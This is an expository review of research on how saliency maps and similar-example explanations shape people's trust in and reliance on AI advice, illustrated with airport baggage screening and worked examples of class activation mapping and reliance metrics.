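# How the type of explanation affects reliance on AI as trust forms, breaks and recovers

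## Trust, reliance and the two main kinds of explanation

Many AI systems give advice and leave the decision to a person. At an airport checkpoint, for example, a screener looks at an X-ray of a bag while detection software analyses the same image. The software labels the image "knife" and adds one of two explanations. It may show the X-ray again, darkened except for the part that counted most towards the label. Or it may show two knives from the training data (the labelled images that developers used to build the detector) that look most like the object in the bag. The screener then has a few seconds to flag or clear the bag. *Impact of EXplainable AI on Trust Evolution with AI Error Severity* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports an online experiment built around this decision.

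Both displays are explanations because they give the screener some idea of why the software produced its answer. Researchers want to know whether such displays change how readily people follow the AI, and whether the effect lasts after the AI makes mistakes.

### Trust and reliance

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automated machines, provides a widely used definition of trust. Trust is a person's attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. Reliance is what the person does with the AI's advice. The screener can follow it, reject it or check it. Verification is any step taken to check it, such as asking for an explanation or opening the bag. Agreement is the share of decisions in which the person accepts or matches the AI's answer.

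If the object is really an umbrella handle, the software has raised a false alarm, meaning it has reported something that is absent. A screener who flags the bag because of the label over-relies on the AI. One who rejects the label and clears the bag achieves error recovery, which means rejecting a wrong answer and giving the right one. The opposite AI error is a miss, in which the software fails to report a knife that is there. Under-reliance occurs when the software correctly reports a knife but the screener clears the bag anyway.

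Appropriate reliance means following the AI when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) stress that this takes some ability to tell the two situations apart. A person who accepts every answer from a very accurate system will score well, but they consider that person to be merely complying. In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found no single agreed definition of appropriate trust and noted that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance.

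Lee and See give examples of misuse and disuse, two terms from older work on automation. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

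Lee and See argue for separating trust from reliance, rather than treating reliance as the visible effect of trust. In their account, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. A screener with a long queue may distrust the software and still accept its answers because there is no time to check them. Raees and Papangelis make the general point that people sometimes have to rely on systems they do not trust. Time pressure can also prevent reliance. In Lee and See's own example, operators who trust the automation and intend to use it may not have time to switch it on.

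There is some evidence that trust and reliance can differ in practice. Lee and See cite work by Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to leave the automated aids unused. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sivaraman and colleagues as finding that explanations can increase confidence in an AI, and that they did not change behaviour. Research on trust between people also has trouble separating trust from behaviour. Some researchers infer trust from how often a player cooperates in laboratory games, but Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, point out that a player may also stop cooperating through error or boredom. A questionnaire about trust and a record of decisions therefore cannot replace each other.

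### Feature-based and example-based explanations

The bright region on the X-ray is a feature-based explanation, one that shows which parts of the input influenced the AI's answer. For images, this is usually a saliency map, which an algorithm computes from the detector's response to the image. The map points the screener to a place in the bag. Wang and colleagues suggest that such explanations appeal to people's wish to find causes, since a screener who suspects a mistake can see what might have caused it.

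The two knives are an example-based explanation, which shows other cases to support or clarify the answer. When these are the stored cases closest to the current one, they are called similar examples, or in some papers similar instances or nearest neighbours. The screener can then reason by analogy, comparing the object in the bag with objects that have already been identified.

A saliency map shows where the evidence is, but the screener still has to judge whether the object there is a knife. Similar examples show what a knife can look like and leave the screener to decide whether the object matches. Either display can look plausible when the software's answer is wrong. In the baggage experiment, the software drew its similar examples from the class it had just named, so if it mistook an umbrella handle for a knife, it would still show two real knives.

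### Formation, violation and repair

A single decision shows little about how a user responds to the AI's earlier mistakes, so many experiments use a series of decisions in three phases. The AI performs well at first (trust formation), then makes a run of errors (trust violation), then performs well again (trust repair), with or without an apology or some other message. The experimenter controls whether the AI's answers are correct and measures how trust and reliance change.

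Much of this scheme comes from research on trust between people. Lewicki and Bunker, in *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* (1996), treated trust as confident, positive expectations about another person's motives in a situation of risk. Tomlinson, Dineen and Lewicki, in *The Road to Reconciliation* (2004), summarise that chapter's account of violations. A violation is an event that contradicts those expectations. The injured party works out who was responsible and how much harm it did, and feels some mixture of anger, hurt and frustration. Repair then takes effort from both sides. If a supplier delivers parts two days late, for example, it can apologise, ideally promptly and sincerely, but the manufacturer has to be willing to resume the relationship before they can rebuild trust.

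Tomlinson and colleagues tested part of this model and found that the quality of the past relationship mattered more to people's willingness to reconcile when the violation was larger. This gives some reason to study trust formation and repair together, since what happens before a serious breach may affect repair afterwards.

In a 2017 interview with Nicole Gillespie, *Trust dynamics and repair*, Lewicki recalled that he and Bunker had started by comparing trust to the children's game Chutes and Ladders, with trust climbing a ladder and a breach sending it down the slide. They found that the metaphor did not work for long relationships with more complex dynamics. It fits experiments on AI advice better, because these usually last minutes rather than years.

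Lee and See applied research on trust between people to machines, and noted where the comparison fails. A machine has no intentions, although it embodies those of its designers. The relationship is also not mutual, because a machine does not care how its user sees it, as a colleague would. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan (2000) in which participants running a pasteurisation plant could hand over control of a pump either to an automatic controller or to what they believed was another operator. The same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Participants' trust was more closely related to their decision to hand over control when they thought they were dealing with a machine.

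Lee and See also divided the information that supports trust in a machine into performance (what it does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A run of correct answers gives people information about performance, and an explanation adds, or appears to add, information about process. Lee and See report that trust can be robust when it is based on several of these kinds of information and fragile when it is based on only one. If so, explanations might soften the fall in trust after an error. This would be useful if a good system had made an isolated error, but much less so if the system had started to fail.

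The idea that a machine might repair trust is more recent. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) traces it to a 2015 study by Robinette, Howard and Wagner and a 2018 framework by de Visser, Pak and Shaw. It defines repair as something the system does in response to a violation. Wang and colleagues use "repair" more loosely, for a phase in which correct answers resume. They cite McKnight and colleagues (1998) for trust formation, Lewicki and Bunker for violation and repair, and a 2024 study of AI by Pareek and colleagues for all three phases.

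For Lewicki and Bunker, who wrote about trust between people, a violation exists in the mind of the injured party. In an experiment with an AI, the violation phase is a stretch of wrong answers, which participants may not notice. A screener who accepts a false alarm without suspicion has suffered no violation in Lewicki and Bunker's sense and has no reason to trust the software less. The scheme also fits doubtful cases poorly. Kelly, van der Werff and Freeney (2025), in *Plain Sailing or Choppy Water*, complain that research on trust between people has concentrated on formation and on repair after a violation, and that there is little on more ambiguous threats to a relationship. An odd-looking saliency map beside an answer that might be right is roughly that kind of threat.

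### Algorithm aversion

Early evidence suggested that when people do notice errors, they judge algorithms much more harshly than they judge each other. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with a total of 2,367 participants. In the basic design, participants acted as admissions officers and used application data to forecast how well real business-school students had done relative to their classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same data. Some participants first saw 15 of the model's forecasts alongside the true results, some made 15 forecasts and saw how they had done, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their cash bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for the next 10 students.

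The model forecast more accurately than people in every study. Human forecasters made 15–29% more error than the model on the business-school task and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by airline passengers. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than participants who had not. Of those who saw both the model and a human make forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, although the difference could have been due to chance in one of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

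Confidence ratings help explain the choice. In the first study, participants with no experience of either forecaster rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 among those who had seen only the model perform. Seeing a human make larger mistakes did not consistently reduce confidence in the human. Algorithm aversion here means this tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it outperforms the alternative.

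Participants made one all-or-nothing choice for the whole set of forecasts, whereas a screener using AI advice can reject the software's answer on one bag and follow it on the next. The model's forecasts also came without explanations.

Later work suggests that the aversion is easier to overcome than it first appeared. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. Wang and colleagues review other qualifications. Kahr and colleagues (2024) found that early errors reduced trust and reliance but that trust could recover quickly, and that reliance might not drop significantly after late errors. Other researchers had some success by showing people that an algorithm could learn from its mistakes (Reich and colleagues, 2023) or telling them that developers had updated the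 model to fix its errors (Pareek and colleagues, 2024). The effect of an error therefore depends on when it occurs and what people believe about the next answer.

### Trust that rises for right and wrong answers alike

Explanations might keep people from abandoning good algorithms too readily by raising their trust. The main difficulty is that an explanation that raises trust in general also raises it when the AI is wrong.

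Suppose an AI judges 100 bags, 90 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and a screener who cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones follows it 80% of the time. The screener follows 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. If an explanation makes every answer more persuasive, so that the screener follows 90% of them, those numbers rise to 81 and 9. Under-reliance halves, because the screener now rejects 9 right answers instead of 18. If the only choices are "knife" and "no knife", rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so correct decisions rise from 74 to 82. But the screener also follows one more wrong answer, which lets a knife through if the AI missed one. Anyone who looked only at agreement or overall accuracy would judge the explanation a success and overlook the increase in wrong answers followed.

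Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability, and resolution as how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If how often the screener follows the system is used as a proxy for trust, the screener in the example ends up almost perfectly calibrated, following 90% of the answers from a system that is right 90% of the time. But resolution has not improved, because the screener is just as likely to follow a wrong answer as a right one.

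An explanation can help users catch errors only if something in it looks different when the answer is wrong and users can see the difference in the time available. For example, a saliency map might show a bright region over an umbrella handle, or the similar examples might be two knives that plainly do not match the object in the bag. In the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, common interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven, worsened it in five and had no explicit effect in six. Those counts cover interventions in general, so they are only indirect evidence about saliency maps and similar examples.

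## How saliency maps and similar examples are made and what they show a user

How the software produces an explanation partly determines whether the explanation looks different when the answer is wrong. Wang and colleagues used common methods in the baggage experiment. They made the saliency maps with class activation mapping and found the examples by searching for the most similar stored images.

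### Class activation mapping

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced class activation mapping for convolutional neural networks, a common kind of image classifier. Such a network passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer has many units, and each unit responds to one visual pattern, such as a straight edge or a round loop. In the last of these layers, unit k produces a coarse grid of numbers called a feature map, fₖ(x,y), with high values where its pattern appears.

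To choose a label, the network adds up each unit's grid to get a total, Fₖ. (Strictly, it takes the average, which differs only by a constant factor.) For each class, it multiplies these totals by that class's own weights, wₖ, which it learned in training and which set how strongly each pattern counts for or against the class. It adds the results to get the class's score, S = Σₖ wₖFₖ, and the class with the highest score becomes the label.

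The saliency map comes from applying the weights before adding up the grid. Its value at each position is

M(x,y) = Σₖ wₖ fₖ(x,y).

The values of M across the whole grid add up to S, so the map divides the score among places in the image.

Suppose a network has only two units and a grid of four cells. The first unit responds to long straight edges and the second to round loops. For "knife", the units' weights are 2 and −1, because loops are evidence against a knife. For "scissors", they are ½ and 1.

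| Cell | Edges, f₁ | Loops, f₂ | Knife map, 2f₁ − f₂ | Scissors map, ½f₁ + f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top right | 4 | 1 | 7 | 3 |
| Bottom left | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 4 | 8 | 7 |

"Knife" scores 8 and "scissors" scores 7, so the software chooses knife. Softmax, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, gives 73% for knife and 27% for scissors if these are the only classes. The software stretches the knife map to the size of the X-ray and lays it over the image, so the top right quarter lights up. The screener does not see the scissors map, which is brightest at the bottom left, and cannot tell that scissors scored almost as high. Zhou and colleagues also show that maps for different classes can highlight different parts of the same image. In their photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covers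 the rounded upper part, and the map for "palace" covers the flat lower part.

Real grids are finer than this but still coarse. The networks that Zhou and colleagues compared had final grids from 7×7 to 14×14 cells. On an image 224 pixels wide, one cell of a 14×14 grid covers a square of 16×16 pixels. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) notes that maps of this size can mark the important part of a hand but cannot separate the edges of individual fingers.

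The method also needs a network that ends in this averaging and weighting. Zhou and colleagues had to modify existing networks to get one, which in most cases lowered classification performance by 1–2%. *Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced a widely used variant that works on more kinds of network. It derives the weights from gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a feature map changed slightly.

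### Occlusion sensitivity

Another way to make a map is to hide part of the image and see how the answer changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across each image and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the network's answer changed to "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. A strong response inside the network doesn't always show what the answer depends on. In a photograph of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but the answer depended most on the wheel.

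*Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) gives each patch the value 1 − p′/p, where p is the probability for the whole image and p′ is the probability with that patch hidden. If hiding a patch lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.2, the patch gets 0.75. If hiding it raises the probability from 0.8 to 0.88, the patch gets −0.1. *Grad-CAM* suggests that such regions may contain evidence for a competing class.

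Class activation mapping runs the network once, whereas occlusion runs it again for every position of the square. Occlusion's result also depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* tried sizes from 10×10 to 90×90 pixels and chose 35×35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Occlusion can also miss duplicated evidence. If a bag contains two knives, hiding either one may barely change the score, so both will look unimportant.

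### How far a map reflects the model

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) defines a faithful map as one that identifies every region with a substantial influence on the output and no others. A user cannot tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it, because a bright patch over a knife looks right whether or not the network used the knife.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed a minimum test. Researchers replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, which destroys its ability to classify, and then compare the new map with the old one. A map that depends on what the network learned should change. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) ran this test on several relatives of class activation mapping. Eigen-CAM and LayerCAM maps had correlations of 1.000 and 0.920 with the originals, so they mostly traced the structure of the image. Grad-CAM++ did better, at 0.683, and the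 original Grad-CAM did better still. But passing the test is only weak evidence that a map is faithful to the network. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the data and the task, and pointed out that nobody knows what the correct map would be.

Some researchers get round this by building networks whose behaviour they know in advance. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) trained a network that could not use the lower part of the image. Most of the methods they examined can still give positive scores to areas the network cannot use. One likely reason is that each cell in the last grid combines information from a wider area, so stretching the grid back over the image is only approximate.

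*Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes the reverse experiment, in which a network learned to rely on a marker added to its training images. The network scored 98% on test images with the marker and 63% on clean ones. On marked images, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map always fell on the marker. On clean images, it still fell on the marker's usual position 92% of the time, compared with 56% for a simpler gradient map. The book presents this as a strength of Grad-CAM, because the map exposed the shortcut. A developer looking through hundreds of maps would probably notice the pattern, but a user looking at one clean image would see a bright patch over an unremarkable part of it.

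Sharper maps are not necessarily better. In the Bangla sign-language work, Grad-CAM++ produced compact maps around the fingers, while the Grad-CAM maps spread over the whole hand. When the network received only the highlighted region, its confidence fell by an average of 97% with the Grad-CAM++ maps and 54% with the Grad-CAM maps. Part of that difference may reflect the smaller area that Grad-CAM++ left visible, but its maps still left out context that the network was using.

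### Retrieving similar examples

A search for similar examples can start from the same feature maps. In the worked example, the totals of 6 for edges and 4 for loops give the object the vector, or list of numbers, (6, 4). The software calculates a vector for every training image, measures its distance from the new image's vector and displays the closest images. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) used straight-line distance and the averaged features of the network's last convolutional layer. In ResNet-50, a standard network, that layer has 2,048 units, so each image's vector has 2,048 numbers.

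Suppose the training set contains a pair of scissors at (5, 4), a knife at (7, 3) and another knife at (6, 2). Their distances from the object in the bag are 1, about 1.4 and 2. A search of the whole set for two neighbours returns the scissors and the nearer knife, so the screener can see that the label is doubtful. A search within the predicted class, as in the baggage experiment, returns both knives and leaves out the scissors, which are the closest match.

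Nguyen and colleagues tested whether showing examples from several species helps people catch an AI's mistakes in identifying birds. Sixty people each judged whether the AI had named the species correctly in 30 photographs, with five examples beside each one. For 33 participants, all five examples came from the predicted species, while the other 27 saw one example from each of the AI's five most probable species. Participants who saw mixed examples rejected 49% of the AI's wrong labels, compared with 22% for those who saw same-species examples. But they also accepted fewer of the correct labels, 80% compared with 91%.

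Mixed examples made participants better at telling right labels from wrong ones, not just more suspicious of all labels. The gap between how often they accepted right and wrong labels grew from 13 to 29 percentage points, an improvement in what Lee and See call resolution. Overall accuracy also rose, from 54.6% to 64.6%, but the test used equal numbers of right and wrong labels, while the AI was right 88.6% of the time on the full set of test images. If the acceptance rates for right and wrong labels stayed the same with that mix, people would be correct about 83% of the time with same-species examples and 76% with mixed ones. Mixed examples would then be worth using only if accepting a wrong label did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

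Examples also do not show why the software considers them similar, so users have to infer this from what the images have in common. *When more precision is worse* (2026), a study using a railway scenario, warned its participants that example images could be too different from the case, too similar to it or unsuited to the decision. In some sets, for instance, all five images showed people far from the tracks, which might lead a user to think distance had influenced the AI.

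The network's measure of similarity may also be too crude for the task. From the bird species the AI rated most probable, Nguyen and colleagues chose the one whose nearest example was most similar to the input image, as measured by the network's own features. This gave the right species 60% of the time, compared with 88% when they used a separate network trained to compare pairs of images.

### Explaining "nothing found"

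Both displays work best when the software has found something. It reports a bag as clear when no part of the image gives enough support to any prohibited class, so a map has no meaningful area to highlight. Wang and colleagues expected that a map would highlight an empty area and that similar examples would be two bags of harmless items, neither of which would tell a screener much. Instead, they gave participants a sentence saying that the AI had found no attributes of a prohibited item or nothing similar to the items in its training data.

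*Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) reported the same problem in a user study. Saliency maps were of negligible use when the classifier had failed to recognise an object, because a map can highlight evidence for a class but cannot show that evidence is absent. A checkpoint screener therefore has no visual explanation to inspect when the classifier misses an object, which is usually the more dangerous error.

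### Finding a cause or drawing an analogy

Wang and colleagues propose that users can reach a judgement by finding a cause in a saliency map or by drawing an analogy from examples. When the software has found something, looking for a cause requires some knowledge of the category, since only a person who knows what knives look like can tell that the software has picked out the wrong thing. Examples can supply some of that knowledge.

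Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) predicted and tested this difference in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*. Bayesian Teaching chooses explanations by simulating the person who will see them. The software tried many sets of four training images, two from each of two categories, and calculated how likely a simulated learner was to choose the AI's answer after seeing each set. A set counted as helpful if that probability was above 0.8. To make the saliency maps, the software used a method closely related to occlusion. It covered each image with 1,000 random masks and averaged the masks, giving more weight to those that left the AI confident in its label.

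The 631 participants, recruited online, saw an image with two possible labels, such as "barn" and "flagpole", and guessed which one the AI had chosen. Each completed 150 trials without feedback, and the AI was wrong in 100 of them. The 15 versions of the task differed in whether people saw maps, helpful or random examples, and real category names.

Without explanations, people mostly assumed the AI would choose the same label they would. They predicted 85% of its correct answers but only 33% of its errors. With saliency maps and helpful examples together, they predicted 79% of its correct answers and 44% of its errors.

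Maps raised people's odds of predicting an error by about half but made them somewhat worse at predicting correct answers. In the barn example, the map showed that the AI had given more weight to a weathervane than to the building, which suggested that it had answered "flagpole". Compared with random examples, helpful ones roughly doubled the odds of predicting a correct answer but had no significant effect on predicting errors. As the team had expected, maps were most useful for spotting errors in familiar categories, and examples were most useful for recognising correct answers in unfamiliar ones.

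These results concern understanding and only indirectly reliance, because participants never saw the AI's answer or decided whether to follow it. *Explainable AI for medical imaging* (2021) used Bayesian Teaching in a study of an AI that diagnosed pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, from medical images. Its eight participants could reliably predict the AI's diagnoses. But the six who had stated whether they agreed with the AI's diagnosis mainly went by that agreement when deciding whether to certify it.

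### How people's own intuitions lead them to override the AI

A person's own view of the case was also central to a study in which people did have to decide whether to follow the AI. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud as they made decisions with an AI's help. Half used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and half guessed a person's profession from an online biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then judged the same cases with the AI's answers, 10 of which were right and 6 wrong.

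For eight cases, participants saw a feature-based explanation from LIME, a method that approximates the AI's behaviour near one case with a simple formula and reports a weight for each feature. The weights appeared as bars or highlighted words. For the other eight cases, participants saw the two most similar training cases, with the AI's prediction and the true answer for each.

| Correct decisions | Alone | With feature weights | With similar examples |
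|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The AI alone was right in 62.5% of these cases, so people with similar examples did better than either the AI or people working alone. Both types of explanation improved decisions when the AI was right. When it was wrong, feature weights made people less accurate than they had been alone, although the evidence was weaker in the income task. Similar examples did not reduce their accuracy.

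The recordings suggested three ways people came to override the AI. Some had a strong view of the answer. One participant, for example, knew that truck drivers can earn good money and ignored the AI's prediction. Others disagreed with how the explanation treated particular features, and still others noticed a sign that the AI was unreliable on this kind of case.

Similar examples made such signs easy to notice because they showed whether the AI had been right about the neighbours. In a rough comparison across both tasks, based on Chen and colleagues' counts, participants answered correctly in 20 of 23 decisions when the AI was wrong about the current case and both neighbours. When it was wrong about the current case but right about both neighbours, they answered correctly in only 9 of 33. This benefit came from showing the AI's predictions for the neighbours alongside the true answers. Two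 labelled knives from the training data would not show the user any AI predictions, so the result may not carry over to baggage screening.

Participants tended to rely less on their own judgement when they saw feature weights. One said the highlighted words made them "think less", and several who had been right on their own deferred to the AI because they could find nothing wrong with its explanation. Participants did not always recognise which display had helped them. Ten preferred examples and eleven preferred feature weights, but seven of those eleven had made better decisions with examples.

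The sample was small, most participants had experience with machine learning, and thinking aloud may have made them more careful than usual. Neither task used images, so the results for highlighted words and bars may not apply to saliency maps. Chen and colleagues treat their statistics as exploratory.

Other studies have produced mixed results, and the choice of examples may be one reason. Chen and colleagues note that an earlier experiment by Wang and Yin found no advantage for examples over feature-based explanations, but it used only examples that the AI had classified correctly, so users didn't see the clearest warning sign, the AI's mistakes. Wang and colleagues report that Leichtmann and colleagues (2023, 2024) later combined feature-based and example-based explanations and found that people made more accurate decisions.

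## How trust and reliance are measured over repeated decisions

Studies of the same kind of explanation can also disagree because some measure how often people accept the AI's answers, some measure how often people change their minds, and others measure how much people say they trust the system. Over a series of decisions, one of these measures can rise while another falls. The acceptance rate can fall even when people treat the AI exactly as before.

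### Advice at once or after a first answer

In a concurrent protocol, the screener sees the X-ray, the AI's label and any explanation together and gives one answer. In a sequential protocol, the screener first judges the X-ray alone, then sees the label and can keep or change the answer. Researchers took the sequential version from studies of human advice, where it is called the judge-advisor system. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which 20 used a sequential protocol and four used a concurrent one, including some that used both.

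Without the first answer, it is unclear whether a person who agrees with the AI was influenced by it. If a screener flags a bag that the AI has labelled "knife", the label may have changed the screener's mind, or the screener may have been going to flag the bag anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, make this their main objection to studies that record a single answer. A concurrent study can add a group that works without AI, but comparing the groups shows only the average effect, not which decisions the AI changed.

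Asking for a first answer also changes the task. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, note that people who have already worked through a case may react differently to advice and anchor on their first answer. This could reduce over-reliance but also make people slow to accept good advice. A checkpoint screener with a few seconds per bag may not have time to answer twice. Schemmer and colleagues suggest instead predicting the first answer from data on people who did the same task without AI, which they also consider an approximation.

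### Agreement, switching and two ratios

Suppose a screener makes 100 decisions in a sequential protocol, answering either "knife" or "no knife" each time. The screener alone is right in 70 of them, and the AI alone is right in 80.

| First answer | AI's answer | Decisions | What the screener does | Final answers matching the AI | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | Keeps all 60 | 60 | 60 |
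| Wrong | Right | 20 | Switches in 14 | 14 | 14 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | Keeps 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Keeps all 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | | 88 | 80 |

Over the 100 decisions, the screener's final answer matches the AI's 88% of the time, and accuracy is 80%. In 70 of the 88 matches, the screener had already chosen that answer before seeing the AI's, so the screener switched to the AI's answer in only 18 decisions. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer, which here is 18 out of 30, or 60%.

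The switch fraction does not distinguish good switches from bad ones. Schemmer and colleagues therefore proposed two ratios:

- Relative AI reliance is the number of switches to a right AI answer, divided by the number of cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right. In the example it is 14/20 = 0.70.
- Relative self-reliance is the number of right first answers kept, divided by the number of cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong. In the example it is 6/10 = 0.60.

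A screener who accepted every label would score 1 on relative AI reliance and 0 on relative self-reliance. That screener would also get 80 decisions right, so accuracy alone could not distinguish blind acceptance from the more selective behaviour in the table.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only when the person and the AI together are more accurate than either is alone. The screener in the example avoids 6 of the AI's errors by keeping right answers, but adds 6 errors by rejecting good advice. Together they are only as accurate as the AI alone, so the screener's reliance is not appropriate by this definition. The more common definition, following the AI when it is right and rejecting its advice when it is wrong, does not require the pair to be more accurate than either alone.

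Both ratios leave out the 70 cases in which the first answer already matched the AI's. If all three answers are the same, it is unclear whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. Leaving these cases out greatly changes estimates of over-reliance. The screener ends up with the AI's answer in 14 of the 20 cases where the AI is wrong, an over-reliance rate of 70%. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 10 cases where the screener's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. The screener switches to the AI's answer in 4 of them, or 40%. Raees and Papangelis give a formula that divides those 4 by all 30 initial disagreements, which gives 13%. Estimates of under-reliance vary too. The screener's 6 rejections of right advice are 7.5% of the AI's right answers, 30% of the cases where only the AI was right and 20% of all initial disagreements.

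Error recovery occurs in 6 decisions, or 30% of the AI's errors. With more than two possible answers, a screener could reject the AI's wrong answer, "knife", but choose another wrong answer, "scissors". The screener would then avoid over-reliance without recovering from the error.

The two ratios can be hard to use in an experiment with separate phases. If the AI makes no errors during trust formation, relative self-reliance can't be calculated because there are no cases to divide by. If all the AI's advice is wrong during the violation phase, relative AI reliance can't be calculated for the same reason. In a phase of ten decisions with the same mix as the table, each person would have only one case for relative self-reliance, so their score could only be 0 or 1. Researchers then have to combine decisions from many people.

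Agreement can always be calculated, but it depends on how often the AI is right. The screener in the table agrees with 92.5% of the AI's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If the AI's accuracy fell to 50% and the screener kept agreeing at those rates, overall agreement would drop from 88% to about 81%. A graph of agreement over time would therefore dip when the AI began to make more errors, even if the screener's trust had not changed.

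### Three views of appropriate reliance

Raees and Papangelis sort the definitions of appropriate reliance in their 22 experiments into three views. The traditional view, used in ten experiments, considers only the AI's answer and the person's final answer. Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness view, also used in ten, adds the person's first answer. The dominance view, used in two, comes from a 2023 paper by Cabitza and colleagues. It distinguishes all eight combinations of right and wrong across these three answers and classes the AI's influence in each as beneficial or detrimental.

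These views differ on the ten cases in the example where the screener and the AI were both wrong. They count as over-reliance under the traditional view and as detrimental reliance under the dominance view, while the appropriateness view leaves them out.

Accuracy was the most common measure in the review, used in 16 experiments. Thirteen experiments measured over-reliance (following bad advice), but only eight measured under-reliance (rejecting good advice).

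Raees and Papangelis list second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept an answer, among the methods that improved appropriate reliance. They list feature-based and example-based explanations under "no effect". Only a few experiments support each entry, and they did not all use the same measures.

The same experiment can lead to different conclusions depending on the measure. Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's answer. Half also saw the words that had influenced the AI highlighted. Each person judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. Relative AI reliance was 39% with the highlights and 30% without, so by this measure the highlights reduced under-reliance, though the difference was at the edge of statistical significance. Relative self-reliance was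 69% with them and 72% without, a difference that could easily be chance. People with AI advice were not significantly more accurate than people alone, so their reliance was not appropriate by the combined-accuracy test.

Casolin and colleagues used such measures to compare types of explanation in an experiment with 274 people. Feature-based explanations, examples and the two combined all failed to improve reliance over advice alone, and people who saw examples relied more on wrong advice.

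Most of this evidence comes from brief interactions with AI. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 experiments tested people without relevant expertise, and seven used a simulated AI. They also note that researchers have paid little attention to how reliance develops as the system's performance changes.

### The 12-item trust questionnaire

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people about it. The most common questionnaire in research on AI predates modern AI systems. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998), a technical report, describes how it was developed, and a journal version followed in 2000. Jian and colleagues wanted to start from the words people associate with trust, whereas earlier questionnaires were based on their designers' theories of it.

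Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged 138 candidate words and wrote their own descriptions of trust and distrust, which produced a list of 96 words. Another 120 people then rated how closely each word was related to trust or distrust, while thinking about people, automated systems or trust in general. Finally, participants rated how similar pairs of words were. Jian and colleagues grouped the words by similarity and used the groups to write 12 statements.

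Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". Respondents rate each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 2 becomes 6, and then average all 12 ratings into one score.

Combining trust and distrust into a single score makes sense only if they are opposites. Jian and colleagues concluded that they were, because words people rated as close to trust were also rated as far from distrust. For automated systems, the two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.95. This shows that the words have opposite meanings, but a person might still report little trust in a particular system and little distrust of it. Someone who answered 1 to every statement would score 3.5, near the middle of the scale, despite having no confidence in the system.

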